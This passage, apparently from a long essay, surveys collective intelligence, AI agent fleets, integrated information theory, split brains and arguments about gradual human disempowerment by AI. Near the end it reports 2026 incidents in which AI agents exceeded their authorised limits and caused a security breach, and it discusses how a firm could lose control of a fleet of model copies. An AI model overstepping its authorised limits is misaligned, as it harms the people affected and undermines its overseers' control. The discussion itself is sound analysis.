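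Experiments show that discussion can even make agents perform worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents of one kind did better when they checked their own answers alone than when they debated. In a further test with ten copies of a small reasoning model, debate reduced the share of problems for which at least one copy had the right answer from 75% to 73%, while checking alone left it at 75%. The two-point drop could easily be chance, but debate also used 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computation. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) found that debate tended to preserve accuracy but made the reasoning less faithful, so a group may agree on a correct answer for reasons that don't support it. It also claims a mathematical limit on what models can gain by reasoning in a closed system, such as a group of agents that only talk to each other, which is close to what Heylighen argued.

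Groups of models may also agree too readily. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) mentions recent work linking dense communication between agents to premature agreement on scientific ideas. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), models that played the participants in a discussion of a logic puzzle agreed more than the people had. A second study, of only five groups, found the opposite on another task, so the tendency may depend on the subject.

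All this gives Evans and colleagues a reason to want people in the network, since people add knowledge that differs from what models have learned and probably make different mistakes. They call teams of people and AI "centaurs", a term from chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers, apparently because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Making different mistakes helps a team only while each partner can correct the other, so the human role in a centaur may be temporary.

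### AI as a library or a market

A model can also be collective because of what it is made from. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (the same James Evans) argue in their 2025 article that large models are cultural technologies, like writing or print, and social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as agents. In a note on the article, Shalizi (CRS, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another.

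The comparison with markets is more informative. A price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know about a product, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without having heard of it. But prices also leave things out, such as the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues think that large models do something similar for written culture. The models summarise more text than anyone could read and let people rearrange it, but they are less accurate about rare or new cases than about common ones. This could make culture more uniform, though Farrell and colleagues also suggest that models with different perspectives might debate each other and find gaps in human knowledge.

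On this view, AI might transform society as deeply as print did, without any machine becoming a superior being. Farrell and Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and date the singularity to the Industrial Revolution, two centuries ago. In *A World of Views* (2014), Veitas and Weinbaum expect a diverse society of human and artificial agents. They trace the process back 2.5 million years to the first toolmakers and prefer to call it an "intelligence expansion". Evans and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion is "already here". These dates are so far apart that the writers seem to be describing a long process, which gives little support to the claim that human minds are about to change suddenly.

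The 2025 article's claim that large models are no more agents than library catalogues has held up less well. A year later, Evans and colleagues were writing about AI agents that persist on a computer, copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and combine the results.

But the two descriptions are compatible. A company is a social technology in Farrell's sense, and it also signs contracts, pursues goals and resists takeovers. A model that began as a summary of human writing can likewise become part of a system that carries out plans. The model's origin in other people's work doesn't determine what it will do or whom it will serve.

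### A society owned by one firm

"Collective" can therefore describe both Heylighen's global brain, which includes billions of people who all contribute something, and the society that Evans and colleagues find inside a reasoning model, which includes no people.

Suppose a firm runs 100,000 copies of its best model. Some propose experiments, and others write programs, look for errors or manage the rest. They exchange messages in seconds, work all night and spend most of their time designing the next model. The group would be plural and social, with plenty of structured disagreement, as Evans and colleagues recommend. Its work would also be an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. His argument assumes machines that can design better machines, and it applies equally well if the designer is a group.

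By the biologists' test, such a fleet might be a better candidate for the next major transition than humanity is, because it has most of what Heylighen and Campbell found missing in human society. They note that the cells of a body are genetically identical, which helps them to cooperate. Copies of a model are also identical, and they have no children to favour. The firm controls how many copies there are and what each one does, and its fleet competes with those of rival firms, whereas a single world society has no competitors. But the fleet might not work as intended, because identical copies share their mistakes and their owner might lose control of them.

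Defenders of the network view can reply that the fleet would still depend on people for electricity, chips, new data and laboratories in which to test its ideas. That dependence could slow it down considerably, and it gives some people power over the fleet. But the fleet could depend on some people without including everyone. A firm might need a few thousand engineers, one or two chip manufacturers and a friendly government, while most of the eight billion members of the global brain had no part in its decisions.

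Evans and colleagues recognise the danger of concentrated power and want institutions in which AI systems with different owners and values check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system, and a court's AI might examine a government agency's. They compare this to the separation of powers in the US constitution. The proposal is sensible, but it is in tension with their statement that "humans remain in the loop", which they present as a fact about the coming society. Nobody would have to design these checks if intelligence automatically grew in a balanced and inclusive way.

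The checks would also have to keep up. A firm that stops for human approval at every step will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Heylighen and Campbell give a similar example of competition, in which a tree that stays short loses its light to taller neighbours. An auditor may have to rent its AI from the company it is auditing. Farrell and colleagues warn that if ownership of large models is centralised, the owners could take most of the benefits. They also note that earlier safeguards, such as libel law and deposit insurance, came only after sustained effort.

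Evans and colleagues also argue that the idea of a monolithic superintelligence leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. Some policies might depend on that idea, but limiting how fast a firm may improve its systems, or requiring outsiders to test them, makes as much sense for 100,000 cooperating agents as for a single superintelligence.

The small amount of evidence from public networks of AI agents doesn't settle what such societies will be like. Evans and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls it "a uniquely messy corpus" and says that some participants on a similar site for agents' research papers may be humans pretending to be AI.

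A better test would measure how much a system's progress depends on people outside the firm that owns it. Researchers could compare how quickly a fleet of agents solves new problems with and without fresh human data, outside experts and user feedback. If progress nearly stopped without them, Heylighen would be right that an isolated AI, like a brain in a vat, cannot improve much on its own, and many people outside the firm would have some bargaining power. If progress continued almost as fast, the fleet would be collective only in the sense that its agents work together.

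## Whether a group could have experiences of its own

A fleet of AI agents may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone and still have no experiences of its own. On the most literal version of the changing-consciousness view, a new conscious subject will appear if people are linked closely enough. Teilhard hoped for something like this at the Omega Point, but he had no measure of consciousness, so he couldn't say how close the links would have to be. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has since proposed such a measure, at least on paper, in his integrated information theory.

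### A rule for counting minds

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, begin with features that they think every experience has, including unity. Someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON" has a single experience of it, not one of "HONEY" and another of "MOON". Tononi and Koch infer that a conscious system must also be a unity, meaning that the whole does something its parts would not do separately.

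A number called Φ (phi) measures this. It is based on a hypothetical cut at the system's weakest point, after which one part no longer influences the other. Φ is how much the cut changes what the system's present state implies about its possible past and future states. If the cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and there is no whole to have an experience. Φ is zero for a heap of sand and for a network in which signals travel only forwards.

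Many overlapping systems in one head have a Φ above zero, such as the cortex, half the cortex, or the cortex plus a few nerve cells. Tononi and Koch add a rule they call exclusion, under which only the system with the highest Φ is conscious and any system that overlaps with it is not. Without this rule, every head would contain many slightly different subjects.

The same rule applies to groups. Two people in conversation affect each other, so together they have some Φ, but much less than either brain has alone. Each person therefore has an experience, but the pair does not. In a small simulation by Tononi and Koch, five clusters of elements each had a Φ of 0.19, while the larger system they formed had 0.03, so only the clusters would count as conscious.

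### Two brains and a widening link

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, connects the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch imagine weakening these fibres little by little, and predict that at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. Their reasoning also applies in reverse, to joining two minds into one. In Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025), Koch suggests connecting his brain to that of his debating opponent, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, and predicts an abrupt transition once the link has enough fibres.

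Suppose Anna's brain has a Φ of 10 and Ben's has 8, in invented units, and the pair has 0.1 while they talk. Engineers then connect their brains and keep adding fibres until the joint figure reaches 9.9. Anna and Ben are still two people, however well they know each other's thoughts. At 10.1 the joint system has the highest value, so under integrated information theory it is conscious and neither of them is. Koch accepts in organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* that the larger mind would wipe out the two smaller ones.

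On this theory, that would be a true phase change in phenomenal consciousness. The control parameter is the strength of the link between the brains, and the order parameter is the number of subjects. The critical value is the link strength at which the joint Φ exceeds the higher of the two brains' separate Φ values. Φ depends only on the present wiring and state, so there should be no hysteresis if the brains stay otherwise unchanged, and removing the last few fibres added would bring back two subjects.

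Unlike freezing, though, this change is abrupt only because of the exclusion rule. Water's density jumps measurably when it freezes, but no physical quantity has to jump between 9.9 and 10.1.

An observer might therefore notice nothing. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes a network of six units that is slightly less integrated than four of its members. The six behave as a highly integrated whole, yet only the four are conscious. Asking Anna and Ben might not help either, since both mouths could say the same things just after the threshold as just before it.

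Exclusion also rules out Teilhard's hope that people would unite and still remain themselves. They could do one or the other, but not both.

### Why the internet would feel nothing

Koch has speculated that the internet might become conscious, according to Nautilus. By the 2015 version of the theory, today's internet falls far short. Messages between people carry far less information than the signals inside each brain, so individual brains still have the highest values. Adding another billion users would not connect any two brains much more closely.

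The computers don't qualify either. Each transistor is connected to only a few others, and Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer, as a physical object, breaks up into many tiny systems with a very low Φ. In their view, this would be true whatever software it ran, even a perfect simulation of a human brain, just as a computer simulating a star does not bend the space around it.

So the global brain could become more intelligent than any person and still feel nothing. Anna and Ben's link might also fail to make their brains a single system in the sense the theory requires if it ran through ordinary chips, even if it carried plenty of information. Special hardware with dense feedback might have a better chance of joining them.

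### Split brains

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes the classic result. A patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed can't name it, because signals from the left hand go to the right half of the brain and the left half controls speech. He still combs his hair when told to use the object.

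In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, Koch concludes that split-brain patients have two conscious minds in one skull. He describes a patient who was asked how many seizures she had had since the operation. Her right hand held up two fingers and her left hand forced them down. Later the right hand showed three and the left showed one, and the two hands began to fight.

Edward de Haan disagrees. At a session recorded in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), he reported on two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. They could not compare objects shown on opposite sides of their visual field, as textbooks describe. But they could report where an object was, and often what it was, anywhere in the field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. De Haan infers that the operation splits perception without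 necessarily creating two conscious agents.

Michael Miller gave a similar task to new patients in Germany and tracked their eyes. He found no sign of unified control in people whose corpus callosum was completely cut. The surprising results came from patients with an incomplete cut. One man's surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Six years later, the man showed no signs of disconnection, and scans showed normal synchrony between the two halves of his brain.

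Koch counts this as support for a sudden split. The results fit a threshold somewhere between no fibres and a centimetre of them, but they fit a steep but gradual curve equally well, because nobody has tested people at many points in between. A centimetre of callosum is still a substantial connection, probably containing tens of millions of fibres. Miller also thinks the man's brain rerouted its signals after the operation, which would mean the result didn't depend only on whether a link of fixed strength was enough. He regards it as an open question whether unified consciousness is all-or-nothing.

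### Twins joined at the brain

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the relay stations deep in each brain. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels. They have different personalities and sometimes quarrel. Egnor cited them in reply to Koch as an example of people who have remained two individuals even though their brains are connected.

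That isn't a refutation, because the bridge may be below the threshold. If one twin tastes ketchup and signals cross the bridge, each brain may produce its own taste. Exclusion allows two similar experiences of this kind, but not a single experience that belongs to both girls, because no conscious system may overlap with another. We can't use the twins' reports to distinguish these cases, since each twin would say that she tastes ketchup in both.

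### The dispute over the theory

The best evidence for integrated information theory comes from single brains. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the skull and record the brain's electrical response. In people who are awake or dreaming, the response is widespread and varied, while in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics it stays local or becomes uniform. This suggests that integration matters for consciousness, but that is also compatible with other theories. These experiments don't test the exclusion rule, on which the joined-brains prediction depends. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a real brain either.

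In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience, a charge others thought unfair. A more useful challenge came in 2025, when the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial test in *Nature*. Supporters of rival theories had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The team then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time.

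The rival was global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Some of each theory's predictions succeeded and others failed. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last about as long as the picture did. Its supporters also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised with one another, which did not happen. This failure is a problem for a theory about connections, though it is not direct evidence about what happens when two brains join.

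The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an older and more damaging objection in 2014. He pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, which does nothing anyone would call thinking, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the same formula when it implies that Anna and Ben have disappeared.

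### A conscious United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches the opposite verdict on large groups. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who think that everything, minds included, is made of matter. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Materialists believe that rabbits are conscious, because rabbits resemble us.
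2. They should say the same of aliens that behave much as we do, even if their bodies work very differently. Refusing would be prejudice in favour of Earth.
3. Some aliens might have minds made of scattered parts. A head could be full of insects that do the work of nerve cells, for example.
4. The United States is also made of scattered parts that exchange huge amounts of information. It reacts to threats and opportunities, and it describes and criticises itself in words.
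5. So materialists should think that it is probably conscious too.

In *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2012) left open whether to accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a relevant difference between rabbits and nations, or lose faith in this style of metaphysics.

The relevant difference may lie in the fourth step. When the United States describes itself, an official has written and understood the description, so the official's mind already explains the words, whereas no single nerve cell understands the sentence it helps a person say. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a similar principle, that a group isn't conscious if it contains conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the principle looks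 ad hoc, might not exclude all real groups, and lets a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads.

Many materialists are functionalists, who think a state is mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of. They have no general reason to accept exclusion, so a group and its members could all be conscious at once. They could also hold that group minds form by degrees, with no critical moment. But if experience depends on a living body that has to keep itself fed, warm and intact, as biological views hold, then a nation has no experiences, and a cable between two healthy people would at most change what each feels.

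Even if Schwitzgebel is right, his conclusion gives little support to the idea of a singularity in human consciousness. The United States would already have been conscious for a long time without its citizens noticing. A group mind could therefore have experiences of its own without changing those of any human.

### Should people want to merge?

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that merging could be a good thing and distinguishes two ways of doing it. A group has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, goals and plans, as a close couple or a good team does. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that its members see, hear and feel the same thing. Danaher and Petersen think people are already drifting towards more of both.

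They give four reasons to welcome this. Friends and lovers want to get past the barriers between them, and a shared mind would remove the last one. Solving hard problems increasingly takes more understanding than one person can have. People who no longer saw themselves as separate would have less reason to be selfish. And one common idea of a meaningful life is belonging to something larger, which might outlive any human body.

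But their account of phenomenological unity has a gap. They count sharing photos on social media as a step towards it. Two people who look at the same photo have similar experiences, but so do two strangers who look at the moon. Similarity alone, however great, doesn't turn two experiences into one.

Danaher and Petersen answer several objections, including that past attempts to put the collective first led to mass suffering. They reply that communists wanted equality and the end of capitalism, not a group mind, and that merging must be voluntary. They argue that a person could consent to merging even if it would dissolve them completely, much as a person may consent to euthanasia. They advise trying moderate degrees of merging before any irreversible step.

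This advice is sensible if merging is gradual, but it could mislead people if integrated information theory is correct. Anna and Ben would enjoy more intimacy with each added fibre, and they would have no warning before the fibre that made them both stop existing. The merged subject might say it was delighted, but it would not be either of the people who had agreed to the experiment.

### What present links carry

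Danaher and Petersen wrote that technology might soon allow people to share experiences to a high degree. BrainNet, which Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington published in 2019, is still far from that. It linked three people at a time in a game like *Tetris*. Two senders could see the whole screen and judged whether a falling block needed turning. Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. The receiver then got a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, which produced a flash of light for "turn" and no flash for "don't turn". The receiver, who could not see the bottom of the screen, decided whether to turn the block. The senders saw the result and could send a correction.

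Five groups of three played 16 rounds each and got 81% right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The receivers also learned to trust the more reliable sender when the researchers corrupted the other's signals. But each sender transmitted one bit at a time, and the receiver got at most four bits in a round. The senders could have conveyed the same information with hand signals. The receiver saw flashes and interpreted them, but did not share the senders' experience of seeing the screen.

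Implants carry much more information. Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes, and the company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Participants use the implant mainly to control computers. Other teams have turned the brain signals of paralysed people into speech, and some implants can stimulate the brain to produce a feeling of touch. In 2025 Chad Bouton's team in New York reported that a paralysed man had used his implant to move another person's hand and had felt some of what that hand touched.

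This links two people, but it resembles a remote-controlled hand more than a shared mind. The callosum has about 200,000 times as many fibres as Neuralink's device has electrodes. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because an electrode can pick up several cells and nobody knows how many fibres a merger would need. Even the centimetre of callosum that kept the German patient's brain united contained thousands of times as many connections as any present implant.

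Brain rhythms can also synchronise without any device. *What binds us?* (2020) reviews studies in which people's brain rhythms synchronised during meaningful contact and the people reported feeling connected, or even merged. Yet two people who watch the same film in separate rooms also show similar rhythms, because the film drives both. Synchrony is therefore weak evidence that two brains form a single system, and even weaker evidence that they form a single subject of experience.

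### Random numbers and world events

The Global Consciousness Project looked for a worldwide mind without connecting people to one another. Roger Nelson, a psychologist at Princeton, started it in 1998. Several dozen electronic devices around the world each produced 200 random bits every second, the equivalent of 200 coin tosses. Nelson predicted that their outputs would deviate from chance when events such as terrorist attacks, New Year celebrations or mass meditations held the attention of millions.

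By the end of 2015 the project had tested 500 events. Their combined result was 7.3 standard deviations from the average expected by chance, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a trillion times. The average effect per event was small, about a third of a standard deviation, so an event would have gone in the predicted direction about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Nelson's team recorded each event's start, end and statistical test before examining the data, which is a safeguard. But no fixed rule determined which events counted or how long they lasted, and such choices can change the result. Edwin May and James Spottiswoode found that the result for 11 September 2001 would not have been statistically significant if the chosen period had been a few minutes shorter or half an hour longer.

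Peter Bancel, who had spent years analysing the project's data, concluded in 2017 that they did not support the idea of a global consciousness. He thought the pattern better fitted a paranormal effect tied to the people who ran the experiment and chose the events. A more ordinary possibility is that a flaw in the choice of events or the analysis produced the pattern. Outsiders could test this by fixing a rule in advance, such as including every event that leads the news in twenty countries, and letting a program set the times.

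A positive result from that test would be astonishing, but it would show only that random devices behave differently when many people pay attention to the same thing. Millions of separate minds could have that effect, if minds can have it at all, without together forming another mind.

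## Social upheaval before, or without, a technical threshold

A society can change abruptly without its members' minds merging. Three writers look for the singularity in such a change, using secular arguments. Shalizi thinks it happened in the industrial age. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks connection between people matters more than computing power, and Jedlička thinks merely expecting a technological singularity could cause an abrupt social change.

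### A singularity that ended in 1918

Shalizi made his case in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a post on his website Bactra that he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". He lists what people expect of a singularity and finds all of it in the long nineteenth century, which he ends in 1918:

- technology grows exponentially, and even geniuses can't foresee where it will lead;
- human life changes in deep and disorienting ways, including people's mentality and social organisation;
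- the old limits of space and time disappear;
- people embrace a fusion of humanity and machines;
- vast, inhuman systems process information and control people;
- these systems keep drawing in more of the world.

The inhuman systems are markets and bureaucracies, which he says calculate ceaselessly without being intelligent in the way people are.

Shalizi's list leaves out a mind greater than the human one, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Vinge could therefore accept every item and still say that the singularity lies ahead. Supporters of the changing-consciousness view would find it harder to dismiss Shalizi, because many of them expect a disorienting change in mentality and social organisation. If such a change is enough for a singularity, one has already happened without making people noticeably wiser.

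Shalizi offers no evidence for the individual items, and some are less exact than others. The telegraph did overcome distance, but "fusion" is a strong word for a weaver operating a loom. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up the idea and divides the period since 1750 into two stages. The British Industrial Revolution opened up new possibilities until 1870, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns of modern life. Shalizi's singularity was over by 1918, about a third of the way through DeLong's second stage. Both agree that there was a break, but they place its end 92 years apart, so it was probably not very abrupt.

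### Connection instead of computing power

In the chapter *Prevail* of his book *Radical Evolution* (2005), Garreau presents Lanier as the main representative of one of three possible futures. In the other two, accelerating technology carries humanity to something like heaven, as Kurzweil expects, or to disaster, as the computer scientist Bill Joy fears. In the "Prevail" future, people muddle through and shape the result themselves. *The Future of Humankind*, Scientific American's review of the book, says the defining feature of this scenario is that people choose their futures effectively.

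Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wants to measure progress by how well people bridge the gap between one mind and another. He imagines Martians pitying humans for living in separate bodies and communicating through coded noises made with their mouths. Speech, writing and drama narrowed the gap. He thinks shared virtual worlds are the next step, because children can invent anything there and share it with others.

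Lanier describes the growth of connection between people as a gradual ramp and says it isn't accelerating, even if technology is. More computing power can reduce connection. For example, someone who phones an automated reservation line soon learns which words it recognises and stops using the others. Lanier argues that because people are more flexible than software, a change in the software usually changes its users more than the software itself.

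Lanier's distinction is useful for judging companion chatbots. They greatly increase the amount of conversation, but two people who each spend the evening talking to a chatbot become no closer to each other.

His claim that the ramp is gradual is weaker. He calls the ramp demonstrable but also says that the most important human things, such as creativity, have no units of measurement. Without a unit, nobody can tell steady growth from accelerating growth. His examples look more like acceleration, since he dates speech to hundreds of thousands of years ago, writing to thousands, and virtual worlds to recent decades, but a list of milestones chosen from memory is poor evidence for either pattern of growth.

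### Two slow catastrophes

Jedlička's argument starts as a criticism of two accounts in which humanity loses control to AI by degrees.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology has needed believers who were well enough to pass it on.

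As AI takes over more work, people lose this influence. Workers who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, like one funded by oil, depends less on its citizens for revenue and can neglect them. AI systems can also spread an ideology that ruins the people who hold it. All this can happen without a sudden advance or a plot by the machines, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't.

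Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society can rescue the others. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have little say. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden attack by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional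 conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario has the form of a phase change, with society's resilience as the control parameter. Resilience declines gradually until it reaches a critical value, and then the collapse is abrupt. But she doesn't say how to measure resilience or what the critical value is, so nobody can yet use the model to tell whether a collapse is close.

### Why Jedlička expects a fight

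Jedlička thinks both accounts portray people as too passive. He says they describe how each harm worsens the next but neglect how people might react and slow the process down. He proposes several mechanisms that could change its course.

He begins with how people interpret AI. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. People will likewise respond to what they think AI is going to do, whether or not they are right. A belief that superintelligence is near can attract money to the companies building it and can also persuade people to stop them.

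Such beliefs become powerful when groups organise around them. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička points to present-day strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or autonomy to it. Displaced workers may be better organisers than the Luddites were, since many will be skilled professionals. Even people who lose their jobs because of bad management can direct their anger at AI.

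Early decisions can also be hard to undo. Britain settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects similar lock-in from early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models or keep them private. Countries will also make different choices. The European Union regulates markets more heavily than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global.

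His last mechanism is psychological. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them politically. He cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that comes from expecting a technological singularity and is powerful enough to redirect AI's development, use or regulation. Protests or a delay in regulation would not be enough. The break might stop the technology before it reached the threshold, in which case predicting a singularity would have prevented it. The technology might arrive anyway, or a government might crush the opposition and entrench the existing order for decades.

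Only some of his mechanisms support this idea. A man who has fallen in love with a chatbot is reacting to a product he already uses, and railway gauges became hard to change because people had already laid the track. Both examples give good reasons to expect AI to develop differently in different places, but they have little to do with anticipating a threshold.

The machine-breakers are also an imperfect precedent, because the machines they attacked already existed. Jedlička admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Marxism is a closer parallel, and it shows that a prediction can change history slowly and in ways its author did not expect. Karl Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and movements that believed him helped to bring about revolutions. But the Russian Revolution came almost seventy years after *The Communist Manifesto*, in a country far less industrial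 than those he had mainly studied.

### Would resistance come in time?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, the same changes would make it harder for them to stop it. Strikes work because employers need workers, and uprisings sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. AI could replace both the workers and the soldiers, and help the authorities predict unrest. Companies and countries would also have a motive to evade limits on AI, because the limits would mean giving up some of its benefits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most such limits to be stopgaps.

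They also describe a self-fulfilling expectation of the kind Jedlička says is missing, in which anticipating AI speeds up disempowerment. If people expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them train as translators and companies invest in software instead, so translation depends on AI sooner than it otherwise would.

Jedlička's charge that Kasirzadeh considers only reinforcing feedback is too strong. In her account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by increasing it. She also asks, in a footnote, how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. Jedlička is right, though, that she says little about opposition that succeeds.

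The main question is whether people resist while companies and armies still need them. Jedlička's mechanism supports his view, because people who act on a forecast act early. But gradual disempowerment might be hard to organise against. In its milder form, the economy booms, most people live comfortably, and they have no obvious reason to protest on any particular day.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt broke out without warning. This is realistic, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. But it makes his thesis hard to disprove, because a decade without a revolt could mean either that he was wrong or that the revolt was still to come.

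### Reactions to AI that doesn't exist yet

The events of 2026 partly test Jedlička's thesis. Reactions to the AI that people expect are more relevant to it than reactions to incidents, to what existing models can do, or to the local burdens of running them.

Before the year's incidents, some people had already reacted to AI they expected to be built. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Then, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the original signatories.

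Fortune (2026) reports that recursive self-improvement was one of their central concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. This is close to what Jedlička describes, because people were organising in response to a threshold they had not reached.

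The letter was more modest than some of the coverage suggested. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a response to a security incident at OpenAI. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a stop or a pause. The incident may have persuaded some of them to sign, but their names don't show how many.

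In September, according to the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing. Eight days later, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

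The letter also complicates Jedlička's division between loyalists and radicals. He expected people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend its expansion, but in the letter more than a thousand of them asked for a way to slow it. A cynic could reply that the leading companies would benefit if rules held back their rivals. Willison discusses the letter alongside a dispute over models that anyone can download, in which Anthropic called for a crackdown on copying models through their outputs but denied wanting to ban open models. So far, the conflict is as much within the industry as between the industry and everyone else.

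### Reactions to incidents and costs

Expectations about future AI mostly led to requests and voluntary promises, but companies paused training after actual incidents. In August, after its AI agents exceeded their authorised limits and caused a security breach at another company, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, which had discovered similar incidents, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

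US officials had already intervened because of what existing models could do. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to restrict access to one of its models and delay its full release.

Texas's pause on data-centre approvals is weaker evidence for a social singularity, even if it slows construction, because people can oppose data centres without having any opinion about superintelligence. Data centres take up land and use a great deal of electricity and water, so a farmer can oppose one because he worries about his well.

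The White House accord of 29 September is harder to classify. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors after a summer of both incidents and warnings. The accord has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

In Jedlička's defence, people's expectations affect how they respond to an incident. If OpenAI had thought its next models would be no more capable than the last, it might have fixed the security hole and carried on. But this makes expectation one cause among several. One could separate them by watching what a company does after it fixes the specific fault. If it resumes at full speed, the incident was probably the main reason for the pause, but if it stays slow because of what the next model might do, then expectations have changed how the technology develops.

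### A tipping point or a dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism has reached "a historic tipping point". But in a prisoner's dilemma, which the title says the labs face, no amount of momentum would be enough to bring about either one.

Suppose two laboratories can each slow down or race. For either one, in invented units, racing against a racing rival is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, slowing down together is worth 3, but racing while the other slows is worth 4. If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, the expected values are

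slowing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

Racing is better by 1 whatever the value of p. Even a laboratory that completely trusted its rival would race, so only something that changes the rewards, such as a law with penalties, could make it slow down.

Now suppose the laboratories fear an accident enough to prefer slowing down together. Mutual slowing is worth 4, and racing against a rival that slows is worth 3. The values become

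slowing: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

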